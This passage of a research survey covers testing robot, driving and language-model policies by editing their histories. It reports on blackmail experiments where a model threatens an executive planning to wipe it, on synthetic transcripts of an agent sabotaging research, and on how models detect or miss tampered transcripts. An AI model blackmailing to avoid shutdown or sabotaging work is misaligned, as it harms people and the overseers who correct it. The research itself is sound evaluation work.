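No pair was correct in all four of its runs. In Put Back, the robot finished handling the block in nine runs but put it in the wrong place in five of them. It moved in the direction its history called for in 16 of 32 runs, no better than chance. With the histories exchanged and the seed unchanged, the direction followed the new history in 3 of 16 comparisons, reversed the wrong way in 3 and stayed the same in 9.

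Changing the random seed altered the robot's joint angles by 0.0674 radians on average, while exchanging the histories altered them by 0.0076, about a ninth as much. The policy's saved actions could be reproduced exactly on a computer, but the robot did not always go in the same direction when it repeated the same starting movements. This experiment is weak evidence about how the policy uses memory, because there were so few clear choices and the operator who assigned the labels knew the conditions. It does show that a difference measured in the policy's output may be too small to affect what a real robot does.

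### Where such pairs exist

The method needs decisions where the current input doesn't determine the correct action, and these are uncommon. Chen and colleagues note that most existing manipulation benchmarks use tasks where the current observation determines the best action. Liao and Cao similarly say that in demonstrations, the expert's action depends almost entirely on the present. For example, a driving policy that can see a pedestrian has the same reason to brake regardless of what happened earlier.

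Even where pairs exist, both histories can be possible but unfamiliar to the policy. Mem-0 completed all 20 of the ordinary Put Back runs that Zhang, Xiang and Chen used to qualify it for the audit. If it had chosen correctly only 72.9% of the time in those runs, the probability of 20 successes would have been about 0.2%. Perhaps the robot corrects some early movements later in the run, or the constructed pairs are harder for the policy than the situations it normally reaches.

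A detector that ignored the outcome searched 96 ordinary episodes to measure how often the audited kind of decision arises naturally. It found such a decision in 86 of them, and classed 52 choices as correct, 22 as ambiguous and 12 as wrong. Episodes with wrong choices succeeded less often, but a run that was already going badly could explain both the wrong choice and the failure. In two further comparisons on held-out data, the audit's measures predicted no better than strong simple baselines.

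The Swap result is the most vulnerable to this problem, because Zhang, Xiang and Chen could not reproduce any of the 24 constructed pairs exactly in ordinary runs. Mem-0 completed 26 of 36 undisturbed Swap episodes. That would be surprising if the episodes often reached the same decision point with both pasts and the policy always took the same branch there. Mem-0 did fail to distinguish the pasts in the constructed histories, but this failure may not extend to the histories it produces itself.

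## How language models respond to edited transcripts

A language-model agent's history is a transcript of its observations and actions. The observations are instructions and messages from people, along with results from tools such as a search engine. The actions are everything the model has written so far, which may include reasoning that users don't see.

Suppose a language model controls the corridor robot. The sensor log records an alarm at step 3, and at step 4 the model writes the note "The alarm sounded, so I should look for an exit." Editing the log changes the transcript's record of the world, as when Xu and colleagues swapped the scores in an agent's log. If the note is edited instead, one of the model's actions is replaced with words it might never have written, which can make the history off-policy.

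An edit of one kind can also affect the other. If the experimenter deletes the alarm from the log but keeps the model's note about it, the model can still learn about the alarm from the note, just as the search agent could have identified Hawaii's governor from its next query. The note also becomes improbable, because the model would rarely mention an alarm that no sensor had reported.

### Less certainty after another model's text

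Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured whether a model's certainty depends on who wrote the text it is reading. They used the entropy of its next-token prediction,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as it spreads probability over more of them.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was given answers to the same 20 prompts, written by itself and four other models. Its predictions had lower entropy on its own answers, especially when they appeared in its own turn of the conversation. The base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed almost no difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey then tested five assistant models on answers from all five, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If the cause were that one model's writing is easier to predict,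 all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. Since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, an increase of 0.4 nats is like going from 10 equally likely next tokens to 15.

This can happen even when the models don't identify the author. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how unlikely the latest token was under the model's own predictions. More surprising input made the model's output less certain, which they measured as higher entropy. For example, assistant models had largely settled on a topic before writing the first word of an open-ended answer, and starting the answer on a different topic raised their entropy.

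This matters for any test that edits the model's own words. Suppose an experimenter rewords the corridor model's note in another model's style without changing its meaning, and the probability of leaving falls from 0.90 to 0.80 just because the model has become less certain. This drop of 0.10 would be a novelty response, because the meaning is unchanged. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured uncertainty about tokens, so their results don't show how much the rewording would affect a decision.

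### Handwritten and resampled sentences

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether inserting sentences into a model's reasoning changes its decisions. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe it at 5 p.m., and in some runs it resorts to blackmail. A second scenario concerns whistleblowing.

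They inserted sentences that might deter the model by raising an alternative, a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern, a pause or a question. The sentences came from four sources:

- The researchers wrote some by hand.
- They took some from other models' reasoning.
- They took some from the same model's reasoning in other runs.
- They resampled the rest, by having the model continue from that point many times and keeping the candidates closest to the intended meaning.

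Macar and colleagues call an insertion on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point. Only the resampled sentences were on-policy. Sentences from the other three sources had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at the five most influential positions in each run and at random positions.

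The sentences from the same model's other runs had the model's usual vocabulary and style, so an unfamiliar style can't explain why they had so little effect. A more likely explanation is that they didn't fit the reasoning just before them. Macar and colleagues also had a program choose sentences using the model's token probabilities, and these had less effect than the resampled ones.

The model's immediate response was also classified, using the 128 characters on each side of the insertion. The three categories were continuing as before, acknowledging the inserted sentence without changing course, and changing the plan.

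| Source of the sentence | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 67.4% | 87.4% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| Same model, other run | 62.0% | 77.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| Another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 25.7% |
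| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 24.5% | 14.0% |

A change of plan followed at least 62% of the off-policy sentences, though these sentences barely affected the final decision. An experimenter who looked only at the next few words would greatly overestimate the inserted sentences' effect on the outcome. Some of the plan changes may have been unrelated to the insertions, because reasoning of this kind often jumps between ideas. The table gives no rate of plan changes in unedited reasoning for comparison.

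On math problems, the model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a model will always ignore text it would not have written.

### What resampling selects

It is tempting to conclude that the model discounts off-policy sentences because someone else wrote them. But once a sentence is in the transcript, the model receives only its tokens. If the experimenter typed exactly the sentence that the model would have produced, the probabilities of everything that followed would be the same. Let $h$ be the transcript up to the insertion, $s$ the inserted sentence, and $q(s \mid h)$ the probability that the experimenter's method chooses $s$. The average effect of the insertion is then

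$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\,p(\text{blackmail} \mid h, s)\,\big] - p(\text{blackmail} \mid h).$$

At a given position, handwriting and resampling differ only in $q$, so any difference between their effects must come from the inserted sentences or their positions.

A resampled sentence chosen for one meaning may also carry other content. In the corridor, "I'm not sure about this" and "That alarm is probably the weekly test" both express doubt about leaving, but only the second gives the robot a reason to carry on. A filter for doubt would accept both. If resampling produces more sentences like the second, its larger effect may come from those reasons rather than from the doubt.

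The examples in Macar and colleagues' paper give this explanation only limited support. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative," is no more detailed than the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this." But it fits its context closely, because it follows a far-fetched idea about how someone might obtain the executive's passcode.

Resampling may also favour certain positions in the transcript, because the experimenter can insert a doubt only where at least one candidate expresses it. The resampled doubts may therefore come mostly from moments when the model was already likely to change its mind.

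For these reasons, a handwritten doubt can have a weak effect even if doubt does influence the model, and the stronger effect of a resampled doubt may be partly due to something other than doubt. The evidence is more convincing when both methods agree, as they do for sentences about the model's own survival, which had almost no effect on blackmail in either off-policy or resampled form.

### Deleted ideas that return

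When an experimenter deletes a sentence from a model's reasoning and lets it continue, the model may write the same idea again. The deletion then seems to have little effect because the idea is back in the history before the model acts.

Macar and colleagues measured how persistent ideas were in the model's reasoning in runs that ended in blackmail. They chose a sentence, resampled the reasoning from that sentence onwards, and searched the new text for the closest match. If the match was close enough, they resampled again from there, and they counted the rounds until no match was close enough. Statements about self-preservation lasted about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category.

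They then measured a sentence's importance using only continuations in which its idea never returned:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $A$ is the outcome with that sentence present, $A'$ is the outcome after resampling, and $T_j$ are the new sentences. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions of outcomes are the same. The divergence was only about 0.001 to 0.003 for statements about self-preservation and higher for sentences that formed a plan.

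Selecting continuations by their later text can create part of this difference. If the model never again mentions threatening to expose the affair, the run is unlikely to end in that threat, whether or not the deleted sentence mattered. The high scores for planning sentences are therefore hard to interpret. The low scores for self-preservation sentences are more convincing, because this kind of selection is more likely to exaggerate a difference than to hide one.

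In another experiment, they deleted an event from the user's message but kept the model's reasoning about it. The model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint was effective, they chose one run in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, kept the reasoning up to a certain sentence, and had the model finish it 100 times.

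The more of the original reasoning the researchers kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint influenced the answer through the reasoning, so an experimenter who deleted only the hint and kept all the reasoning would measure a small direct effect, even if the hint had determined the answer.

### Flagging an edit and resisting it

Many safety tests use a prefill, which is text that an experimenter places in the model's turn for it to continue. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can distinguish such text from their own. They asked models about everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept only questions that the model answered the same way across all seven rewordings.

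The inserted text argued either for or against the model's usual choice. It was an unfinished stretch of reasoning, the opening words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply followed by a request for a final answer. Wang and colleagues recorded *resistance* when the model's final answer differed from the position in the inserted text. They then measured *detection* by asking the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. They asked this after the model had given its final answer, so the question couldn't influence that answer.

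Claude Opus 4.5 responded as follows to text that argued against its preference:

| Inserted text | Flagged | Flagged but followed | Resisted without flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of an answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The model flagged none of the unedited responses, so a general tendency to flag text as not its own can't explain these results. False-positive rates were also at or near zero for most other models. The highest was 7.9%, for Gemini 3 Flash on unedited reasoning.

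Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08, so a model's return to its usual answer is poor evidence that it has identified an edit. When the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 often changed its answer but still attributed that reply to itself. In one case, the inserted reply gave a manicured lawn as its preference. Opus 4.5 switched to a wildflower garden and explained that its first answer had followed convention.

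A model can flag edited text and still follow it. When the edit supplied the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 followed most of the text that it later flagged. Discarding every flagged trial would remove cases where the edit influenced the answer and keep many where the model resisted it.

Resistance may often reflect the strength of a model's preference. Opus 4.5 resisted more when its usual answers were more consistent, while its detection of edits hardly changed. Wang and colleagues also asked the model about ethics and whether it would endorse statements such as wanting more power. On these questions, its resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%. Its balanced accuracy at detecting edits, the average of its success rates on edited and unedited text, fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. When it objected, it criticised the question or described the inserted text as its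 own mistake.

The same ambiguity would affect an edit to the corridor model's note. If the experimenter replaces the note with "Nothing unusual so far" and the robot still leaves, that doesn't show that the model detected that the note was false. The model may have relied on the sensor log, or it may strongly prefer to leave.

### Style, preference and context

To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the inserted texts without changing their position or arguments. They compared the results using odds ratios. An odds ratio of 4.73, for example, would correspond to an increase in the detection rate from 10% to about 34%.

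Rewording had a large effect on detection in the three Claude models, with odds ratios of 4.73 for Opus 4.5, 5.73 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Arguing against the model's preference had a smaller effect in these models, with odds ratios of about 1.7 to 1.8, and the Haiku result could have been due to chance. In Gemini 3 Flash, rewording had no detectable effect, but arguing against the model's preference had an odds ratio of 3.72.

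Resistance depended far more on preference than on wording. Arguing against the model's usual choice had odds ratios from 6.5 to 32.4 across eight models, while rewording had almost no effect on average. So when experimenters have to insert text in a style that isn't the model's own, the style may make the text easier to detect without changing the final choice. There were exceptions, such as a drop of 21 percentage points in Gemini 3 Flash's resistance when one model reworded the start of an answer.

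These results also help explain why off-policy sentences had weak effects in the blackmail scenario. Macar and colleagues used sentences that the same model had written in other contexts, and these had little effect despite their familiar style. Wang and colleagues' reworded texts influenced the answer about as much as the originals did. Their style was unfamiliar, but they still addressed the question. Fit with the context may therefore matter more than style. The experiments used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

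An experimenter can make inserted text harder to detect by imitating the model's style. When Wang and colleagues gave the writer of each text five examples of the model's ordinary responses, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. Its resistance also fell, but by less, so a low detection rate doesn't show that an edit is neutral.

A model that rarely detects edits in ordinary tests may still be sensitive to style. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1.0% of texts in capital letters but 95.7% of those rewritten in cute, misspelled internet slang. Such an extreme style might also lead a model to role-play, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

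### Marks left by the editing software

A model may respond to traces of the editing procedure instead of the edited event. Wang and colleagues found one such trace when they reloaded saved transcripts into their testing software. The software had stored an identification code with each of GPT-5.2's messages and sometimes added that code to the end of the message before sending it to another model. The code was visible in the raw request but not in the software's transcript viewer.

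Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these codes as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. In ordinary chats, leaving the codes in changed its answers about authorship by 24 percentage points. In coding transcripts, the change was about 8 points in the opposite direction, but that is only about four of 47 transcripts. An experimenter should therefore compare the raw requests for the original and edited histories.

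A model's stated reasons can also be misleading. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned an unusual format or structure, mostly a marker that opens a block of reasoning. But the unedited responses that Wang and colleagues print for this condition contain the same marker, so the marker alone can't distinguish edited from unedited responses.

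Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. Gemini claimed to remember the reasoning in a transcript that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all the coding transcripts it was shown, including most of its own successful ones.

High detection rates mean little without unedited transcripts for comparison. In one safety test, Wang and colleagues gave models synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent had already begun to misbehave, for instance by sabotaging research. In 88% of cases, Opus 4.5 said it hadn't written the earlier messages. But it is hard to get a model to misbehave this way naturally, so the researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written itself and couldn't calculate a false-positive rate. Opus 4.5 may have recognised that the text wasn't its own, or it may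 have denied writing it because of the misconduct.

### Models rarely mention an edit

Asking a model about an edit can change what it reports. Opus 4.5 detected inserted reasoning that opposed its preference with 72% balanced accuracy, which rose to 96% when Wang and colleagues let it reason before answering. Accuracy fell when their question didn't mention tampering.

Warning Opus 4.5 before it answered also changed its answers, raising its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points. The warning also made the model depart from its own unedited replies more often. When the reply came from an earlier turn, the rate rose from 1% to 12%. Detection questions should therefore come after the action under test, because a warning is another event in the history.

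Models almost never mention that a transcript has been changed unless they are warned or asked. Wang and colleagues took 198 public conversations and replaced one of the assistant's turns in each with text from another source. They asked 14 models to rate how likely a particular turn was to have a different source from the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

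When asked only to continue the conversations, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. The models continued the task about as often whether or not the transcript contained a replaced turn. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, a turn was replaced with an irrelevant passage about a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the passage and resumed the original subject, although it had rated the passage as certainly inserted when asked directly.

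Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models' reports of a prefill depend on a different internal mechanism from the one that makes them less certain after unfamiliar text. An edit could therefore change a model's probabilities without the model reporting anything unusual, so an experimenter can't treat the absence of a report as evidence that the edit looked natural.

These detection rates may not hold for newer models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening in frontier models, some faster than expected. If models' responses to edited transcripts are changing too, experimenters will need to remeasure detection and resistance for each model they test.

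## Control edits and control policies

Inserting an alarm without the lamp into a quiet recording raises the corridor robot's probability of leaving from 0.05 to 0.40. This could be a learned reaction or a novelty response. An experimenter can distinguish the two by comparing the alarm with a control edit, which is about as unusual but has no meaning for the task. They can also make the same edit for a control policy, whose training differed in a known way.

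### A chime that means nothing

A control edit tests whether any equally odd change would have had the same effect. Suppose no chime has ever sounded in the corridor. The experimenter inserts one at step 3 of the same quiet recording, rebuilds the robot's memory and queries the robot again at step 6. The probability of leaving rises from 0.05 to 0.30, an increase of 0.25. The alarm raised it by 0.35, so 0.10 of the alarm's effect is specific to the alarm.

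Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, made the same subtraction for models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. They edited the reasoning, kept the camera images the same and measured the average distance $d$ that the planned path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase:

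$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}.$$

Rewriting the decision in the reasoning text of the model Alpamayo-1.5, for instance from nudging left to nudging right, moved its path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. Deleting the text moved the path only 0.005 metres more than a paraphrase. The model AutoVLA showed the opposite pattern. Compared with a paraphrase, changing the decision moved its path 0.26 metres more, replacing the text with dots moved it 0.44 metres more, and deleting the text moved it 0.67 metres more. An experimenter who only deleted AutoVLA's reasoning could have mistaken a response to missing text for a response to what the text meant.

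The result depends heavily on the choice of control. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that random sentences changed robot policies' actions more than swapping the named object for another visible one, and that naming an object that wasn't in the scene changed them least. Measured against random sentences, the object swap would seem to have a negative effect. Even a paraphrase can be a poor control. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), rewrites that kept the meaning sometimes shifted a model's internal representations more than edits that changed it.

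A matched control can use the same editing tool on something unimportant. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six driving policies by erasing a pedestrian from real camera images and filling the gap with artificial background. Pasting similar patches onto empty road had 5% to 17% of the erasure's effect, so editing marks explain little of the response. Darkening and tinting whole images to resemble night moved every policy's plan further than erasing the pedestrian did. This shows that the policies are unsteady, but darkening changes the entire image, so it is a poor measure of how strange the erasure was.

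The chime isn't a perfect match for the alarm either, because it is a new sound, while the inserted alarm is a familiar sound without its usual lamp. Suppose the corridor also has a lift bell that never affects what the robot should do, and a door light always follows it. Inserting the bell without the light would be a better control, because it would create the same kind of contradiction as inserting the alarm without the lamp.

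Subtracting the response to a control edit can also remove part of the reaction being tested. If the robot learned from alarms to leave after any loud sound, part of its response to the chime comes from that learning, and subtracting the response makes the reaction to the alarm look too small.

### What subtraction assumes

Let $r$ be the learned reaction to the alarm, and let $n_A$ and $n_C$ be the novelty responses to the alarm and the chime. Let $i$ be the extra change, positive or negative, when a learned reaction and a novelty response occur together. The subtraction then gives

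$$(r + n_A + i) - n_C = r + (n_A - n_C) + i.$$

The result of 0.10 equals the learned reaction only if the strangeness of each insertion affects the robot by the same amount ($n_A = n_C$) and the effects are additive ($i = 0$).

Subtracting the response to a placebo from the response to a drug in medical trials relies on similar assumptions. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* treats equal placebo effects and additivity as separate assumptions. Additivity failed in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, where the total effect was smaller than the sum of the drug and placebo effects, and the gap grew with the placebo effect. One possible reason is a ceiling on how much a patient can improve.

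A probability also cannot exceed 1, which limits how much the alarm's meaning can add to a novelty response. Suppose the alarm and the chime are equally strange, and that strangeness and the alarm's meaning can each independently make the robot leave. The robot carries on with probability 0.70 after the chime and 0.60 after the alarm. The alarm's meaning therefore makes it leave in $1 - 0.60/0.70$, or about 14%, of the cases where it would otherwise have carried on. Without any novelty response, this would raise the probability of leaving from 0.05 to about 0.19, an increase of 0.14.

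If the alarm's meaning instead multiplies the odds of leaving by a fixed factor, the increase is only about 0.03. The same measurements imply a reaction of 0.10, 0.14 or 0.03, depending on how the two effects combine, so experimenters should report the original probabilities as well as the difference.

An experimenter can use a threshold instead of subtraction. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested PlanT 2.0, a driving policy whose input is a list of objects, by deleting objects one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes. Merely reordering the list can change the policy's plan, so they first measured the effect of reordering. They counted an object as relevant only if deleting it changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres. The effects of 99% of reorderings fell below each threshold. This method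 doesn't assume additivity, but it ignores any reaction below the threshold.

### An irrelevant event

The robot might respond to any event in the corridor. To test this, the experimenter can insert a familiar event that has no bearing on the task, such as a cleaning cart rolling past. If the cart and the alarm change the action equally, the reaction isn't specific to alarms. The irrelevant detours that Zhang, Xiang and Chen added to a robot's past served this purpose. The difficulty is making sure that the inserted event is irrelevant.

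*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) is an early large test of this kind. For each scene, five people watched a 20-second recording from a Waymo self-driving car and marked every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian that would influence a human driver. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant.

The researchers then deleted road users from the whole recording and had six models forecast the car's path again. Each model made several forecasts, and its error was the average distance between the car's actual path and the closest one. The average absolute change in this error was as follows:

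| Road users deleted | Change in forecast error |
|---|---|
| All relevant | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant | 0.131 m |
| Irrelevant, as many as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary | 0.089 m |

Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error almost as much as deleting the relevant ones. But deleting relevant road users had nearly three times the effect of deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones. Much of the response to irrelevant deletions therefore seems to come from how many road users disappear. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that nearly empty scenes may have been rare in training. The equal-number comparison doesn't control for distance. Relevant road users were 28 metres from the car on average, compared with 49 metres for all road users, and the models usually responded less to deletions of distant road users.

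These are forecasting models, not driving policies. A forecaster can reasonably use road users that a driver ignores, for instance to infer where the road goes, and some of the models seemed to do this. The measure is also indirect, because a forecast may move from one side of the recorded path to the other without changing its error. After a relevant road user is removed, the recorded path may also no longer be the right answer.

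*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) criticised the test for labelling road users individually but deleting the irrelevant ones as a group. Suppose two parked vans block the same lane. Removing either van alone changes nothing, but removing both opens the lane, so the group deletion removes a real cause. In the paper's simulated crowds, a pedestrian often changed course when more than two individually irrelevant neighbours were removed together. Labellers can also miss indirect causes, such as a pedestrian who makes someone else step into the car's path.

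Deleting one road user at a time has the opposite weakness. As Roelofs and colleagues had pointed out, it misses redundant causes, such as two pedestrians who both block the car.

Rahimi and colleagues removed one simulated pedestrian at a time and compared the models' estimates of each pedestrian's effect with the simulator's. The models' errors were about ten times smaller for irrelevant pedestrians than for relevant ones, and the researchers concluded that the models were already partly robust. But an irrelevant pedestrian's true effect is close to zero, so a model that ignored everyone would also have small errors for irrelevant pedestrians. The models tended to underestimate the effects of relevant pedestrians.

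### Stronger and weaker events

The experimenter can insert alarms at several volumes and compare how likely the robot is to leave. If louder alarms called for leaving more often in training, a robot that has learned to react to alarms should be more likely to leave as the volume rises. A robot that responds the same way to anything unusual would not show this pattern.

A novelty response can also grow with the size of an edit. For example, robots succeeded less often the further the camera moved from its normal position. The experimenter should therefore insert alarms at volumes from the training range, and chimes at the same volumes. If the policy becomes more likely to leave as the alarms get louder, but not as the chimes do, novelty is a less likely explanation.

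A graded test can also miss a reaction that the policy has learned. In *PlanT 2.0*, the paper that introduced the policy, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) moved the simulated car closer to a parked vehicle that was about to pull out. The planned speed fell as the gap narrowed, but below 6 metres it jumped to 36 kilometres per hour. They explain that the policy had never encountered such a late manoeuvre in training. A test at only 10 and 4 metres could have suggested that the policy speeds up as danger increases.

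A learned response can also be abrupt. In another test, Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car while oncoming traffic blocked the way around an obstacle. The planned speed jumped when the car's angle reached about 10 to 15 degrees. The expert in the training data began to turn only when the road was clear, so the policy had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it could go.

### A direction predicted in advance

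An unfamiliar input may change an action, but it is less likely to change it in the way the experimenter specified beforehand. Checking for the specified change is the strongest test when there are many possible actions, as when Zhang, Xiang and Chen's robots chose the donor's tray out of four.

The corridor robot has only two options, so an arbitrary change has a good chance of going in the predicted direction. If unfamiliar inputs move the robot towards its best blind guess, its probability of leaving rises from the normal 0.05 towards 0.10. That can't explain a rise to 0.40, but the oddity policy could produce one. A corridor with several doors and a different alarm for each would allow a more precise prediction.

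Yang and colleagues checked whether driving policies moved away from the pedestrian. Of 121 cases where the plan moved, seeing the pedestrian increased the distance in 43 and reduced it in 42. They also examined 787 cases where the policy would plan a path within a metre of the pedestrian if it couldn't see them. Seeing the pedestrian moved the plan and increased the clearance, each by at least half a metre, in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

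Many of the 787 cases came from changing the speed in the policy's input to 4 or 8 metres per second, although the recorded car was usually stationary, so the speed could contradict the images. At the recorded speed, the policies avoided the pedestrian in 1 of 53 cases, which is also 1.9%, so the contradiction doesn't explain the low rate.

The researchers also committed to seven predictions based on images from Boston before testing them on images from Singapore. Four held, including the prediction that darkening the image would move every plan more than erasing the pedestrian would. Committing to predictions in advance prevents experimenters from choosing a favourable direction after seeing the results.

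A policy can respond to an edit's meaning without following it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to a changed decision than to a paraphrase, but in the unedited outputs that Manalu and colleagues examined, it steered to the side it stated in only 71 of 155 cases.

Failing at the original task also does not show that a policy has followed an edit. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) gives robots an instruction with a changed meaning and counts lower success at the original task as better separation between the two instructions, but a confused robot would fail at that task too.

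Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, combined edits that should leave an action unchanged with edits that should change it by a known amount. Let $R$ be the size of the response to the first kind, relative to the normal action, and $S$ the fraction of the required change that the policy makes after the second. With both limited to between 0 and 1, the score is

$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}.$$

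A policy that ignores its input scores zero because it has $S = 0$, even though its $R = 0$ looks ideal. For example, robots without a wrist camera picked up a distracting object in only 12% of trials, but found the requested object in only 48%.

Across 36 trained policies, Liu and colleagues compared the score with how well each robot avoided failures in trials designed to expose shortcuts. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the score, 0.44 for $1-R$ alone and 0.38 for $S$ alone.

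### Policies trained from other random seeds

The robot's response to the inserted alarm might be an accident of its random starting weights. To check, the experimenter can train several robots on the same data with different seeds and make the same edit for each. The experimenter should report each robot's results separately, because an average increase of 0.35 could mean that all the robots respond moderately, or that half leave reliably after an alarm while the others ignore it.

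If robots trained from different seeds respond the same way, the response is typical of this training procedure, but that doesn't necessarily mean they learned it from alarms. Disagreement between seeds doesn't rule out learning, since the robots may have learned to follow different signals.

What the seed changes also matters. Manalu and colleagues repeated their tests with three seeds, but they used released models without further training. They therefore tested whether results varied between runs of the same model, not whether another trained model would respond the same way.

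### A policy for which alarms meant nothing

A control policy can test whether the robot's response came from learning what alarms mean. The experimenter trains a second robot in a corridor with the same alarms and lamps. Leaving is the correct action in the same share of episodes as before, but the experimenter now chooses those episodes at random. Both robots are then equally familiar with alarms, and an alarm without a lamp is impossible in both corridors.

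Suppose inserting an alarm raises the original robot's probability of leaving by 0.35 and the second robot's by 0.30. Alarms were never a signal for the second robot to leave, so most of the original robot's response could have occurred even if it hadn't learned that alarms were such a signal. If both robots respond equally to novelty and the effects are additive, only 0.05 of the original robot's increase comes from what it learned about alarms.

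The comparison with the chime gave 0.10 because it tests something different. Its result includes the effect of anything special about the alarm, such as its volume. If the chime raised the second robot's probability by 0.20, the alarm would have an extra effect of 0.10 on both robots, and that effect would be no evidence that the original robot had learned what alarms mean.

Differences between seeds could also account for the 0.05. Suppose the alarm's effect has a standard deviation of 0.08 across seeds. With five robots of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

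$$0.08\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.05,$$

which is as large as the difference itself. Reducing it to 0.02 would take 32 robots of each kind.

These figures show that the original robot's action depends on the inserted alarm, but they provide little evidence that it learned to react to the alarm alone. It may have learned to react to an alarm only when the lamp is also present. To test that, the experimenter can give both robots ordinary histories with an alarm and a lamp. If these raise the original robot's probability of leaving by 0.85 and the second robot's by almost nothing, the original robot has learned to react to the two signals together.

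Using a control policy can lead to an underestimate of the effect of novelty. Alarms predict nothing in the second robot's training, so it may learn to ignore them and then respond less than the original robot to an alarm without a lamp. The difference between the robots would make the learned reaction look too large.

The *PerturBot* experiments come close to this control. In successful demonstrations, the robot always lifts after closing its gripper. A robot trained on them lifted in 82% of trials even when the gripper had closed on nothing. When Liu and colleagues added recordings of random movements and failed attempts, the rate fell to 44%. Adding the same duration of successful demonstrations instead lowered it only from 82% to 80%. The content of the added data therefore mattered far more than the amount, although the recordings of random movements and failed attempts may also have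 improved the robot's movements in other ways.

### Natural episodes that differ in the event

A policy may respond to an edited history in a way that never occurs in ordinary use. To check, the experimenter can compare natural episodes that end in the same view, some with an alarm and some without. The corridor robot behaves differently in the two kinds of episode.

Like any comparison of recordings, this one can't separate the alarm's effect from the lamp's or rule out a shared cause. Naturally occurring alarms without a lamp would help, but if the bulb fails once in 10,000 alarms, collecting 20 such cases would take about 2 million episodes.

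Researchers can sometimes stage both versions of an event instead of editing the input history. Liu and colleagues compared grasps that secured an object with grasps that closed on nothing. The robot trained on successful demonstrations lifted after 94% of secure grasps and 82% of empty ones, so the outcome of the grasp made little difference. When the training data included all of the researchers' changes, the figures were 92% and 24%. Yang and colleagues plan to record the same street scenes with and without a pedestrian.

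### Which claim each result permits

| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Inserting the alarm changes the action, with no controls | The action depends on this edit |
| A well-matched meaningless edit changes the action just as much | There is no evidence of a reaction specific to the alarm |
| The alarm has a larger effect than the matched edit | Something about the alarm matters beyond general strangeness, but its size depends on how the effects combine |
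| Familiar irrelevant events leave the action unchanged | The policy doesn't respond to every event |
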